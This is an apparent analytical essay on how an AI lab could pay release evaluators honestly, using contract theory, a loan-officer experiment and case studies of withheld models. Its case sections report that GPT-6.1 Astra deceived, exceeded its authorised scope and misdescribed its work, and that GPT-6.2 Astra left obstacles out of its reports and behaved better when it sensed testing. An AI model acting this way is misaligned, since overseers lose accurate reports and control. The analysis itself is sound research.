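Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, study a harder case, in which pay can't depend on the outcomes of accepted options either. In one of their examples, a roof fault may show up only during a long, heavy rain years after the purchase, too late to affect the home inspector's fee. The buyer can base pay only on the test result and the decision to buy. But they assume that everyone can see the test result, so the inspector can be careless but can't lie about it.

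Under these conditions, paying for bad results encourages effort only if careful testing makes bad results more common. If one option in five is good and the tests are equally reliable for good and bad options, a tester who guesses will call half the options bad, while one who is right 90 percent of the time will call 74 percent bad. Paying for bad results then rewards care, and Chade and Kovrijnykh call this "rewarding for bad news". If four options in five were good, the principal should pay for good results instead.

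When exactly half of the options are good, careful and careless testers report bad results equally often, so a payment based on the result can't reward care. When the share is close to half, the principal stops paying for effort, however valuable the information would be. In the venture capital example, exactly half of the options are good, which is why the fee cancelled out of the effort constraint. The fund could still motivate its adviser because it saw the returns on its own investments.

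A lab could therefore use a flat decline fee by itself only if it expected most systems to fail and could verify every finding. The second condition is harder to meet, because the evaluator's conclusion depends partly on judgement.

Chade and Kovrijnykh also consider a principal who examines options one at a time until one is good enough. The principal does best to pay nothing until the search ends with a purchase. When the contract rewards bad news, a bad result raises the agent's expected later pay instead of earning an immediate fee. A lab that tests successive versions of a model could do something similar by paying the evaluator for rejected versions only once it releases one. The evaluator would then earn nothing by rejecting every version, but would also have a reason to approve one eventually.

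### Releasing more in order to learn more

The fund in the example always follows its adviser's recommendation. Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, asks whether a principal should sometimes change the decision to give the expert better incentives. One case in the thesis is a project whose prospects stay unknown if the principal declines it, so the expert must be paid the same amount when it is declined, whether its prospects were good or bad. The expert's investigation can lead to any degree of confidence in the project, and the contract determines how confident the expert must be before the project goes ahead.

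Flat pay gives the expert no reason to learn more within the range of beliefs that lead to a refusal. The principal can narrow that range by accepting projects that look slightly worse than break-even. The principal loses very little by doing so, and the expert's incentives can improve substantially. If the principal can offer the expert a choice of pay schemes, the principal may therefore undertake too many projects under the best contract, but never too few.

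The choice of pay schemes matters when going ahead is the sensible default. In that case, the best contract in one of Zermeño Vallés's examples offers the expert three options:

- recommend against the project and receive a fixed wage;
- recommend the project and receive the same fixed wage;
- recommend the project and receive a bonus only if it succeeds.

An expert whose investigation found nothing useful can take the middle option and endorse the project without betting on its success. If every recommendation to go ahead had to be a bet on success, the best contract could instead lead to too many projects being declined. More generally, Zermeño Vallés proves that three options are enough if additional effort brings steadily diminishing returns. Keppo and Li's adviser does not need the middle option, because their investigation always ends in one of two findings. At a lab, the middle option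 would let an evaluator distinguish "I tested this thoroughly and it is safe" from "I found no reason to stop you".

The argument for accepting extra projects applies less well to AI releases, because it depends on the principal knowing where break-even is and bearing all the losses from a mistake. A lab that gave too little weight to harm to the public would already be releasing too many systems, and this adjustment would lead it to release more.

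### Taking away the safe answer

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evaluation instead of approving a release. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, gives a reason to restrict such compromise answers. An agent who knows little will choose a compromise because it is never badly wrong, so the agent loses less by staying uninformed when a compromise is available.

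Szalay illustrates this with three possible states: two extremes, each with probability 3/8, and a middle one with probability 1/4. Each state has its own best action. The principal and the agent each lose 4 if the middle action is taken in an extreme state or an extreme action is taken in the middle state. They each lose 16 if the action suits the opposite extreme.

An uninformed agent chooses the middle action and loses 3 on average. An agent who knows the state loses nothing, so information is worth 3 to the agent. If the principal forbids the middle action, the uninformed agent loses 7 on average and the informed one loses 1. Information is now worth 6, so the agent will investigate at a cost of 3.5, which it would not have done without the ban. The principal and agent together then lose 5.5, including the cost of investigating, instead of 6. If investigating costs more than 4, the ban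 increases their combined loss.

The agent in this example shares the principal's losses and does not respond to bonuses. Keppo and Li's adviser cares only about pay and effort, so banning an action would not motivate that adviser in the same way. Szalay also studies an agent who responds to money, in which case the principal leaves the intermediate actions available but pays less for them.

The kind of compromise an evaluator recommends matters to a lab. Postponing a decision indefinitely lets an ill-informed evaluator hide their lack of knowledge and produces no new evidence. Releasing the system to a small group of users is also a compromise, but it provides some evidence of how the system behaves, which counts in its favour under Zermeño Vallés's argument. A lab that wanted to discourage evasive answers would do better to start with those that produce no evidence.

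### An experiment with bank loan officers

Loan officers face nearly the same problem as release evaluators. They recommend approving or refusing applications, and usually don't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) tested several ways of paying loan officers. The 206 officers they recruited from Indian banks had a median of ten years' experience and made 14,675 decisions on 676 real applications that a bank had already processed.

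The officers reviewed applications in sets of six. In each set, four applications had led to loans that were repaid on schedule, one had led to a loan that went bad, and the bank had rejected the other. The table gives the payment for each decision in rupees. Its last three columns show what an officer would have earned on a full set at these rates, counting the rejected application as a bad loan.

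| Scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Declined | Approve all six | Decline all six | Get all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 80 |

The baseline contract pays a flat fee for declining and a bonus for good approvals, the same form as the contract in the calculation above. It gives officers little reason to work, because an officer with perfect judgement earns only 20 rupees more than one who approves everything. Under the high-powered scheme the difference is 200 rupees. Under the origination bonus, which pays for every approval, the officer with perfect judgement earns 40 rupees less than the one who approves everything.

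The high-powered scheme relies on a fine, but a bank could create the same incentives without one by adding 100 rupees to every payment. Officers would then earn 150 rupees for a good approval, nothing for a bad one and 100 for a refusal. This contract also pays a flat fee for declining, but with much higher stakes. Protecting officers from fines (limited liability) would cost the bank an extra 100 rupees per application.

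Cole and colleagues' averages for officers who received their bonuses immediately show what the schemes did:

| Result | Baseline | High-powered | Origination bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Defaulting loans declined | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| All decisions correct | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Bank's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

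The high-powered scheme helped officers catch bad loans without raising the overall share of correct decisions. Profit is a better measure than that share, since an officer who approved every loan would have been right two-thirds of the time. After adjusting for differences between sessions and officers, Cole and colleagues estimate that the scheme raised profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan, or about 3 percent of the median loan. The evidence that it reduced approvals of defaulting loans is weaker. Approvals of these loans fell by 11 percentage points in one comparison, but by only 6 points when they compared the same officers and the same files, a difference too small to rule out chance.

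Officers on the high-powered scheme also put in more effort, opening about 0.4 more sections of each file, when the average was about five. Cole and colleagues report a larger increase, of 0.8 to 1.2 sections, where officers had to pay 3 rupees for each additional section. But another of their tables gives the same numbers as rupees spent. If they are rupees, the increase would be less than half a section.

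Under the origination bonus, an officer who cared only about money would have approved every application without reading it. But the officers declined 16 percent of applications, and their effort did not clearly fall. Cole and colleagues attribute this to concern for career and reputation. Effort also varied more between officers than between pay schemes. Under the baseline, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort read 45 percent more sections than one at the 25th, while the high-powered scheme raised reading by 23 percent. A lab might therefore gain more from choosing conscientious evaluators than from refining their bonuses.

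The experiment does not isolate the effect of the decline fee, because the schemes differ in several payments. Bad outcomes were also common in the experiment, and each officer judged dozens of cases.

When Cole and colleagues paid the bonuses three months late, the extra effort under the high-powered scheme disappeared. Delay is a particular problem for a contract with a flat decline fee, because the employer can pay the fee at once but has to wait for an outcome before paying the bonus. If the adviser in the venture capital example valued the delayed bonus at 80 percent of its face value, the fund would have to raise the bonus from 1/3 to 5/12 to keep the adviser working, and its net return would fall from 1.05 to 1.025.

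## Could a lab release some declined systems at random to check its evaluators?

A fund that cannot see what happened to the companies it declined can occasionally invest against its adviser's advice and watch the result, instead of paying a flat decline fee. In Proposition 2, Keppo and Li prove that this brings the fund as close as it likes to the profit it would make if it could see every outcome. An AI lab using this method would release a few of the systems its evaluator advised it to withhold.

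### How forced investments replace the missing outcomes

The fund starts with the contract that would be best if it could see every return. It then chooses a small probability ε and announces two rules:

- After the adviser reports, the fund makes a random draw. With probability ε it invests whatever the adviser said. Otherwise it makes the best decision it can, given the report.
- The adviser earns a bonus only when the draw forces the investment. The bonus is then 1/ε times what the original contract would have paid for the same report and return.

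The proof has two steps. The first shows that the expected bonus is the same as before whatever the adviser does, because the bonus is 1/ε times as large but is paid with probability ε. The adviser therefore investigates just as carefully, reports just as honestly and costs the fund the same on average.

The second step bounds the fund's investment losses. The fund loses only when the random draw makes it invest in a company it should have declined. It then gives up a guaranteed 1 for a return of at least 0, so it loses at most 1. This happens with probability at most ε, so the fund's expected net return falls by at most ε.

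In the three-return example, the fund loses even less from forced investments, only 0.2ε, because half of the companies are in the low state and investing in one of them loses 0.4 on average.

| Chance of a forced investment | Bonus, as a multiple of the sum invested | Net return |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, because all returns are visible | 0.17 | 1.100 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.67 | 1.050 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.67 | 1.080 |
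| 1 in 100 | 16.7 | 1.098 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 167 | 1.0998 |

The flat decline fee left the fund with 1.05, so forcing one investment in four does equally well and forcing fewer does better.

The result assumes that a bad choice loses at most 1, which is true for an investor who can lose only the stake, and that bonuses have no tight cap. Keppo and Li acknowledge the second assumption and leave the trade-off between bonus size and profit to later work.

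The adviser also has to trust the result of the draw. After a recommendation to invest, the fund invests whatever the result, and the draw determines only whether it owes the adviser a bonus. If the fund made the draw in private, it could always claim that no bonus was due.

### Why every option needs some chance of being chosen

Scaling pay by 1/ε also appears in an older theory of paying for predictions that determine which outcomes are observed. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. In the latest forecast, solar has a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind has a two-in-five chance. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-in-three chance. The company pays experts for improving on the previous forecast and will choose whichever option looks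 more likely to make a profit.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert falsely reports that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker who wants honest predictions about every option must give every option a positive chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will never choose. Both would expect the same score from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief. The decision maker can fix this by sometimes choosing each option and dividing the score by the probability of choosing that option. Chen and colleagues compare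 this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for more.

To get honest forecasts of how declined systems would have done if released, a lab would have to release some of them at random. The chance of release can be tiny, but it must be above zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that the principal then has to take options that the forecasts show to be worse, and proposes scoring experts on other evidence instead.

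Competition between experts is another way to avoid the random draw. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two experts forecast the result of each option, and one expert's gain is the other's loss. The principal can then take the option with the best average forecast, and the experts still have reason to be honest. A lab would need two evaluators for each system, and it would still see no outcome when both advised against release.

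A lab might prefer to skip bonuses and promote whoever turns out to have the better record. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) shows that this can distort decisions. In the model, a decision maker and an adviser each want an observer to judge them the better informed, and the observer sees only the results of the options chosen. When the two choose at the same time, a suitable scoring test identifies the better informed in the long run. But with two options, one safe and one risky, no scoring test can do that and also secure more than half of the best achievable welfare. Choosing at random would secure half. The decision maker sacrifices good outcomes to win the test, and a lab's leaders might do the same if their standing depended on proving their evaluators wrong.

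### Following the advice and paying in shares

A lab doesn't need predictions about every option. Chen and colleagues show that if it asks only for a recommendation, it can follow the advice every time and still give the expert reason to be honest. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how the expert must be paid in that case. They require that, whatever the expert believes, the expert does best by recommending the best option and honestly predicting its result.

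Paying for accurate predictions fails this test because the expert would recommend whichever option is easiest to predict. In one of their examples, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a standard accuracy score, the expert prefers to recommend the bad action. This would be a serious problem for a lab, since withholding a model has a very predictable result.

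Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the expert's pay must either rise linearly with the principal's payoff or stay flat. Besides the recommendation, the expected payoff is the only thing about the outcome that such pay can strictly reward the expert for reporting honestly. The pay therefore amounts to a share of the outcome, which the principal either gives to the expert or sells at a rising price.

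Suppose the expert may buy any number of shares m for a total price of m²/2, and each share pays whatever the project returns. An expert who expects a return of 1.2 does best to buy 1.2 shares, which cost 0.72 and should pay 1.44, for an expected profit of 0.72. Buying 1.0 or 1.4 shares would bring 0.70. The number of shares bought therefore reveals the return the expert expects. The rule also forbids paying anyone for the project's failure.

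The contract with a flat decline fee does not give the adviser a share of the fund, but it could still motivate the adviser in the venture capital example because the fund knew that every company was in one of two states and knew the chance of each return in both. Oesterheld and Conitzer's expert, by contrast, might hold any belief about the outcomes. If the adviser finds a company that returns 2 with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise returns nothing, the average return is 0.8, so the fund should pass. But the adviser expects 0.133 from recommending it, which is 40 percent of the bonus of 1/3, and only 0.1 from the decline fee. An adviser with a share of the fund would recommend passing. An evaluator could face the same temptation with a model that was likely to be a hit but had some chance of causing a disaster, because a bonus for very good outcomes does not depend on how bad the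 other outcomes are.

A share is safer in this respect but expensive. In the venture capital example, the best linear share left the fund with only 1.008. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers a principal who knows neither what the expert could find out nor what it would cost. The contract with the best worst-case guarantee gives a single expert half of whatever the principal gains over its expected payoff without advice. Random choices do not improve that guarantee. The contract also fails under limited liability if the payoff can be negative, as a lab's can.

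### What random release would cost a lab

In the three-return example, we can work out the trade-off that Keppo and Li leave open. Let B be the largest bonus the lab can pay and L the expected loss from releasing an unsafe system instead of withholding it. Both are in the example's units, where the amount invested is 1.

The original bonus was 1/6, so the scaled bonus is 1/(6ε). It can't exceed B, which means that ε must be at least 1/(6B). Half of the systems are unsafe, so random releases cost the lab εL/2 for each system it evaluates, or at least L/(12B). The flat decline fee costs 0.05 more than the contract with visible outcomes. Random release is therefore cheaper only if

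L/(12B) < 0.05, or L < 0.6B.

In the venture capital example, L was 0.4, so a fund that could pay a bonus of more than two-thirds of its stake would do better with forced investments. A lab has much more to lose. Suppose one unit is $1 million, so that a thorough evaluation costs the evaluator about $16,700 in effort. If the lab can pay a bonus of up to $1 million and releasing an unsafe system would cost $100 million, then B is 1 and L is 100.

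The lab would then have to release at least one in six of the systems that its evaluator had correctly found unsafe. This would cost an average of $8.3 million per system evaluated, to avoid $50,000 in extra pay. To break even, the lab would need to release only one in a thousand of these systems and offer a bonus of $167 million.

A better design helps a little. Keppo and Li's scheme pays nothing when the fund was following the adviser's recommendation, even if it invested and saw the return. A lab sees how every system its evaluator recommends turns out, so it can pay the release bonus every time and scale up only the decline bonus, which rewards advising against release. It can also raise the release bonus from 1/6 to 5/24 and lower the decline bonus to 1/8 before scaling, with average pay still at 0.10. If the release bonus were any higher, the evaluator would do better to recommend every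 system.

With these bonuses, ε must be at least 1/(8B), and random release beats the flat fee if L is below 0.8B. In the $100 million case, the lab would release one in eight unsafe systems, at an average cost of $6.25 million per system evaluated.

Combining random release with a smaller flat fee does not change this limit. Each dollar the lab adds to the expected decline bonus lets it cut average pay by 40 cents, but the extra releases cost it L/(2B) dollars. Both rates are constant, so if the lab loses money on the first dollar it adds, it also loses money on every later one.

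Random release does save money when the possible faults are minor. If a new feature could cost the lab at most $300,000 in refunds, releasing one in eight of the rejected versions would cost about $19,000 per evaluation and avoid the $50,000 in extra pay.

### Would a smaller release be enough?

A lab can release a system to some people and not others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes options ranging from a fully closed model, through staged release and access over the internet, to weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. Under "structured access", users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off.

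A lab could therefore limit a trial release of a declined system to vetted users, to a few weeks, or to a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other computers). It would have to keep the model on its own servers, because a developer cannot withdraw or monitor a model once people have downloaded the weights (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) already advises developers who plan to publish a model's weights to begin with a more restricted release and to go further only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. Using such trials to set evaluators' pay would also involve selecting systems at random and including some that the evaluator had advised against.

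A trial reduces the possible damage, but it also reduces what the lab learns. Let u be the chance that the trial exposes a serious fault in an unsafe system, and let s be the chance that it appears to expose one in a safe system. The lab pays the bonus B if the evaluator advised against release and the trial exposes a fault. Compared with the flat fee alone, running trials with probability ε reduces average pay by ε(u − s)B. If T is the expected loss from putting an unsafe system through the trial, the trials cost εT/2. They are worth running only if

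T < 2(u − s)B.

For a full release in the example, u is 60 percent and s is 20 percent, which gives the earlier limit of 0.8B. The table shows how much a trial would have to reduce the loss from an unsafe system if B is 1 and the loss under a full release is 100.

| Unsafe systems exposed (u) | Safe systems wrongly suspected (s) | Largest worthwhile loss (T) | Reduction needed from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
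| 60% | 20% | 0.80 | 125-fold |
| 20% | 1% | 0.38 | 263-fold |
| 5% | 1% | 0.08 | 1,250-fold |

Making the release smaller achieves almost nothing on its own. Suppose the lab gives the model to one in a thousand of its intended users, and each user is equally likely to cause an accident. The expected damage falls to a thousandth, but if accidents are rare, the chance of seeing one falls to about a thousandth too. Both sides of the inequality therefore shrink by about the same factor.

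A trial becomes worthwhile when the lab can catch faults before they do damage. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can stop a session when it sees the model trying to get around a restriction or a user asking for help with an attack. The trial then still exposes most unsafe systems, but the loss is much smaller. A limited trial is therefore promising mainly because the lab can monitor the model and switch it off.

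Such trials could also reveal mistaken recommendations to withhold, which the lab otherwise hardly ever sees. One month without problems proves little, but if an evaluator's rejected systems go through repeated trials without problems, the evaluator is probably too cautious or not doing the tests. Random selection matters because if the leaders chose which rejections to try out, they would probably choose the ones they already doubted, and an evaluator could learn which rejections would escape scrutiny.

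### What a careful trial hides

Safeguards can make it impossible to tell whether a warning was right. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) models an adviser who warns that a project may need unusually intensive work. If the team uses its standard method, the project fails if the warning was right and succeeds otherwise. If the team uses a more expensive, intensive method, the project succeeds either way, so the only evidence about the adviser comes from an occasional separate review.

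The adviser in this model cares about reputation and can exploit the difference. In the equilibrium that Lashkery and Lukyanov construct, the adviser's reputation improves after a test, and the adviser then withholds the next project. The following team therefore never learns the standard method from its predecessors, so it chooses the intensive one, which rarely tests the adviser. The occasional reviews eventually expose a poor adviser, but this can take a long time.

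An evaluator who disliked being checked could likewise press for the tightest safeguards on every trial. Safe and unsafe models would then both complete their trials without incident, and the difference between u and s would shrink towards zero.

How much a trial reveals also depends on what the evaluator warned about. A month with vetted users is a good test of a warning that the model deletes files or ignores instructions during ordinary work, but a poor test of a warning that it would help criminals. A lab gives vetted users access because it trusts them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so their behaviour reveals little about what an attacker would do. A time-limited trial misses harms that build up slowly, and a sandboxed trial misses harms that need an internet connection. For the dangers that most worry labs, a trial safe enough to run may come close to repeating the evaluator's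 own tests.

### The people who would bear the risk

Under random release, a lab would put some systems into public use after its own evaluator had called them unsafe. The people harmed would not have agreed to take part, and the lab's purpose would be to save money on evaluators' pay. Drug trials also assign risks at random, but the participants consent, and doctors run the trials when they do not know which treatment is better. Here the lab would already have paid an evaluator who judged the system dangerous.

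A lab could miss this if it counted only its own losses. Suppose an unsafe release would do $100 million of damage to other people but cost the lab only $500,000. The lab would set L at 0.5, which is below the limit of 0.6, and conclude that random release was the cheaper way to keep its evaluators honest.

The lab would also struggle to make the scheme credible. Chen and colleagues call a commitment to risk options known to be undesirable "possibly noncredible", even for decisions such as choosing between solar and wind. Leaders who had just read that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would, and should, ignore a random draw in favor of release. An evaluator who foresaw this would expect no bonus for the most serious warnings, which are the ones the lab most needs someone to investigate properly.

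Hosted trials can answer much of the objection if the likely harm falls on users who have accepted it and the lab can stop the trial at once. These conditions limit the trials to systems with modest faults, such as a model that makes costly mistakes in its users' accounts. Users' consent is not enough when a failure could hurt people outside the trial, for example through a cyberattack or a pathogen.

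But if the most serious warnings are exempt from random release, an evaluator can avoid being checked by describing every fault as catastrophic. The lab would need to check those warnings without releasing the model, such as by having a second team repeat the tests.

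## What becomes visible after an AI release is declined?

A lab may learn something about a withheld system without releasing it at random. For example, a rival may launch a similar model, the lab may sell a repaired version, or the lab's staff may work with the original for months. Such evidence meets the observability condition only if the lab can learn from it how the withheld system would have turned out, and the evaluator accepts it as a basis for pay.

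Three cases in which a lab publicly held back a model show how far AI releases meet that condition. These cases probably make withheld systems look more visible than they are, because a lab that quietly drops a model leaves no case to examine.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its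 authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

These findings amount to a prediction that, in everyday use, customers would have caught the model exceeding its instructions and misdescribing its work. A full release would have tested that prediction quickly, because such faults appear without criminal misuse.

OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision, along with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card's main findings: the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These comparisons leave out the withheld model, because GPT-6 Astra is the one OpenAI had released in early September.

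If an evaluator had been promised a bonus for correctly opposing GPT-6.1 Astra, the release of GPT-6.2 Astra would not settle whether the bonus was due. The evaluator could argue that the warning was right because OpenAI needed another version just to get back to the standard of September. A colleague who had favoured release could reply that GPT-6.2 Astra also reports its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released it anyway, so perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were tolerable too.

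The release of GPT-6.2 Astra does help estimate what it cost OpenAI to withhold its predecessor. If Astra does everything customers wanted from the earlier model, OpenAI lost between two and seven weeks of sales, depending on when in October the earlier model would have launched. A lab can therefore put a rough upper limit on the damage from a mistaken refusal even if it never learns whether the refusal was mistaken.

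A bonus clause would also have to define a declined release. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) described the decision as a delay, while *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) treated it as final. GPT-6.2 Astra might count as the outcome of the delayed model on the first reading, but it is a different product on the second.

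Even a single release can involve several systems. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. All the variants with full production safeguards refused these requests throughout.

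An evaluator who had warned about the early variant would have been right, but the released product would have shown no sign of the problem because the warning had led to its repair. Product reviewers had a similar difficulty. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI believes some of those who criticised GPT-6.2 had missed last-minute improvements.

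OpenAI also released two cheaper models from the withheld model's generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. A good record for Terra would be mildly reassuring about how OpenAI trained that generation. It would be weak evidence about Astra, whose trouble came with greater persistence in completing tasks, according to Jain's statement as reported by Beaumont.

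### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave vetted partners access so they could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic warned both that the model could do this work and that criminals would do serious damage with it if anyone could use it.

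Restricted access gives good evidence of the model's abilities. A partner that runs the model on its own code soon learns whether the model finds real flaws, and Anthropic can confirm the result. Like any trial among vetted users, however, it gives poor evidence of the harm a general release would cause. A bonus for correctly judging the model's abilities could have been settled within weeks, but not one for correctly predicting harm.

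Anthropic was also worried about the model's own conduct. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, records that Anthropic considered it the best aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The two judgements are compatible because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Both are hard to check because months of good behaviour with a limited number of partners are weak evidence about rare misbehaviour.

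Anthropic later released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with safeguards. On 1 September it launched Fable 5.1 and limited Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). These releases show that Anthropic found a way to sell similar technology that it was willing to accept, but not what would have happened if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

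By then the software had changed as well. Attackers could no longer use the flaws that partners had repaired, so even an unrestricted release of the original model in September would have been a different experiment from one in April. A start-up's prospects can also change while a fund hesitates, but the fund's refusal does not normally prompt other people to work on making the investment safer.

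### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

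Of the three cases, this one comes closest to meeting the observability condition. After nine months, anyone could download the same model that OpenAI had withheld, with no safeguards. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Under a contract that paid for "decline" only after a very bad outcome, the evaluator would have earned nothing, which might have been unfair. Researchers had spent the nine months studying how to detect machine-written text, and the public had heard a lot about the danger. OpenAI published its statement about misuse on the day it released the full model, so it based the statement on experience with the smaller versions. Machine-written spam is also seldom labeled as machine-written.

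Outsiders could have supplied evidence earlier. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer science graduates, published an imitation of GPT-2 of the same size. A small team could do that because OpenAI had described the method and the computing cost was modest. A leading model of 2026 is much harder to copy.

### Where the evidence comes from

The three cases and the practice of the labs suggest six routes by which evidence about a withheld system can arrive.

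| Route | Same system, same safeguards? | How soon? | Who can verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's comparable system | No. Model, safeguards and users all differ | About five months after Mythos Preview | Anyone, for the parts the rival releases |
| A later version with fixes | No. The fixes may remove the disputed fault | Seven weeks after the GPT-6.1 Astra decision | Outsiders can test the new version, but only the lab can compare it with the old one |
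| Restricted access | Often the same model, with trusted users and closer monitoring | Almost at once | The lab and its partners |
| Internal use | Often the same model, used by staff under internal controls | Almost at once | Usually the lab alone |
| A delayed full release | Yes, in the case of GPT-2 | Nine months | Anyone |
| A leak of the model itself | Same model, with no outside safeguards | Unpredictable | Anyone with a copy |

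The five months in the first row run from Mythos Preview to 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). The equivalent in venture capital is a competing fund taking the risk and everyone seeing the result.

OpenAI, the rival lab, took much the same precaution against much the same danger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, and that it kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. A start-up that one fund finds too risky may appeal to another, but labs that agree about a danger will all hold back the same thing, so none of them learns from the others what an open release would have done.

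Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would provide a sharper test because their publishers cannot enforce safeguards on other people's computers. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and based on an index of general ability, so it may be a poor guide to hacking or biology. It also covers only models that companies had released. A model still inside a lab can be well ahead of those, which adds to the wait for a comparable open-weight model.

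Even a three-month wait would be too long for a bonus, since a delay of that length eliminated the extra effort in Cole and colleagues' experiment with loan officers.

Internal use provides evidence sooner, and that evidence is good for some faults. An engineer who gives a model real work for a month will notice if it exceeds its instructions or hides a failure, which are the faults OpenAI reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI's staff used that model after September, the company may know far more than the public about whether the evaluators were right. Internal use is poor evidence about misuse, because few employees will try to build a weapon. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test or knows it is being watched, and the GPT-6.2 system card reports more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

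When evidence about a withheld model stays inside the company, it is held by the same people who owe the evaluators' bonus. Leaders who privately learn that the model was dangerous can save money by not disclosing it. When a fund checks a start-up's fate in a commercial database, its adviser can check the same record. Evaluators at a lab would need a similar right to see the internal logs.

Internal use may soon matter more than the other routes. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that its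 new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

If labs did keep their best models to themselves, outsiders could no longer learn from delayed full releases, and repaired versions would become rarer. Outsiders would mostly see what the models produced. Mills gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Such a proof shows how much the world may lose when a lab withholds a model, but it doesn't show whether the model would have been safe to release. Labs also naturally publish their successes.

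Unreleased models have also caused incidents inside and outside labs, and a serious one can confirm a warning.

When employees talk to reporters, the public may learn that a lab withheld a model and why, but not what would have happened if the lab had released it. News about GPT-6.1 Astra first came out this way, in the Wall Street Journal. If the model itself leaks, people can see what unrestricted users do with it. This happened in early 2023, when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA models on application and someone posted the files online within about a week. But basing evaluators' pay on such leaks would give them a reason to welcome the theft of a lab's models.

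### When the lab sees only some outcomes

The routes are unreliable, but the contract can tolerate a good deal of some kinds of unreliability. Let q be the chance that the lab eventually learns how a declined system would have turned out, and suppose for now that q is the same for safe and unsafe systems.

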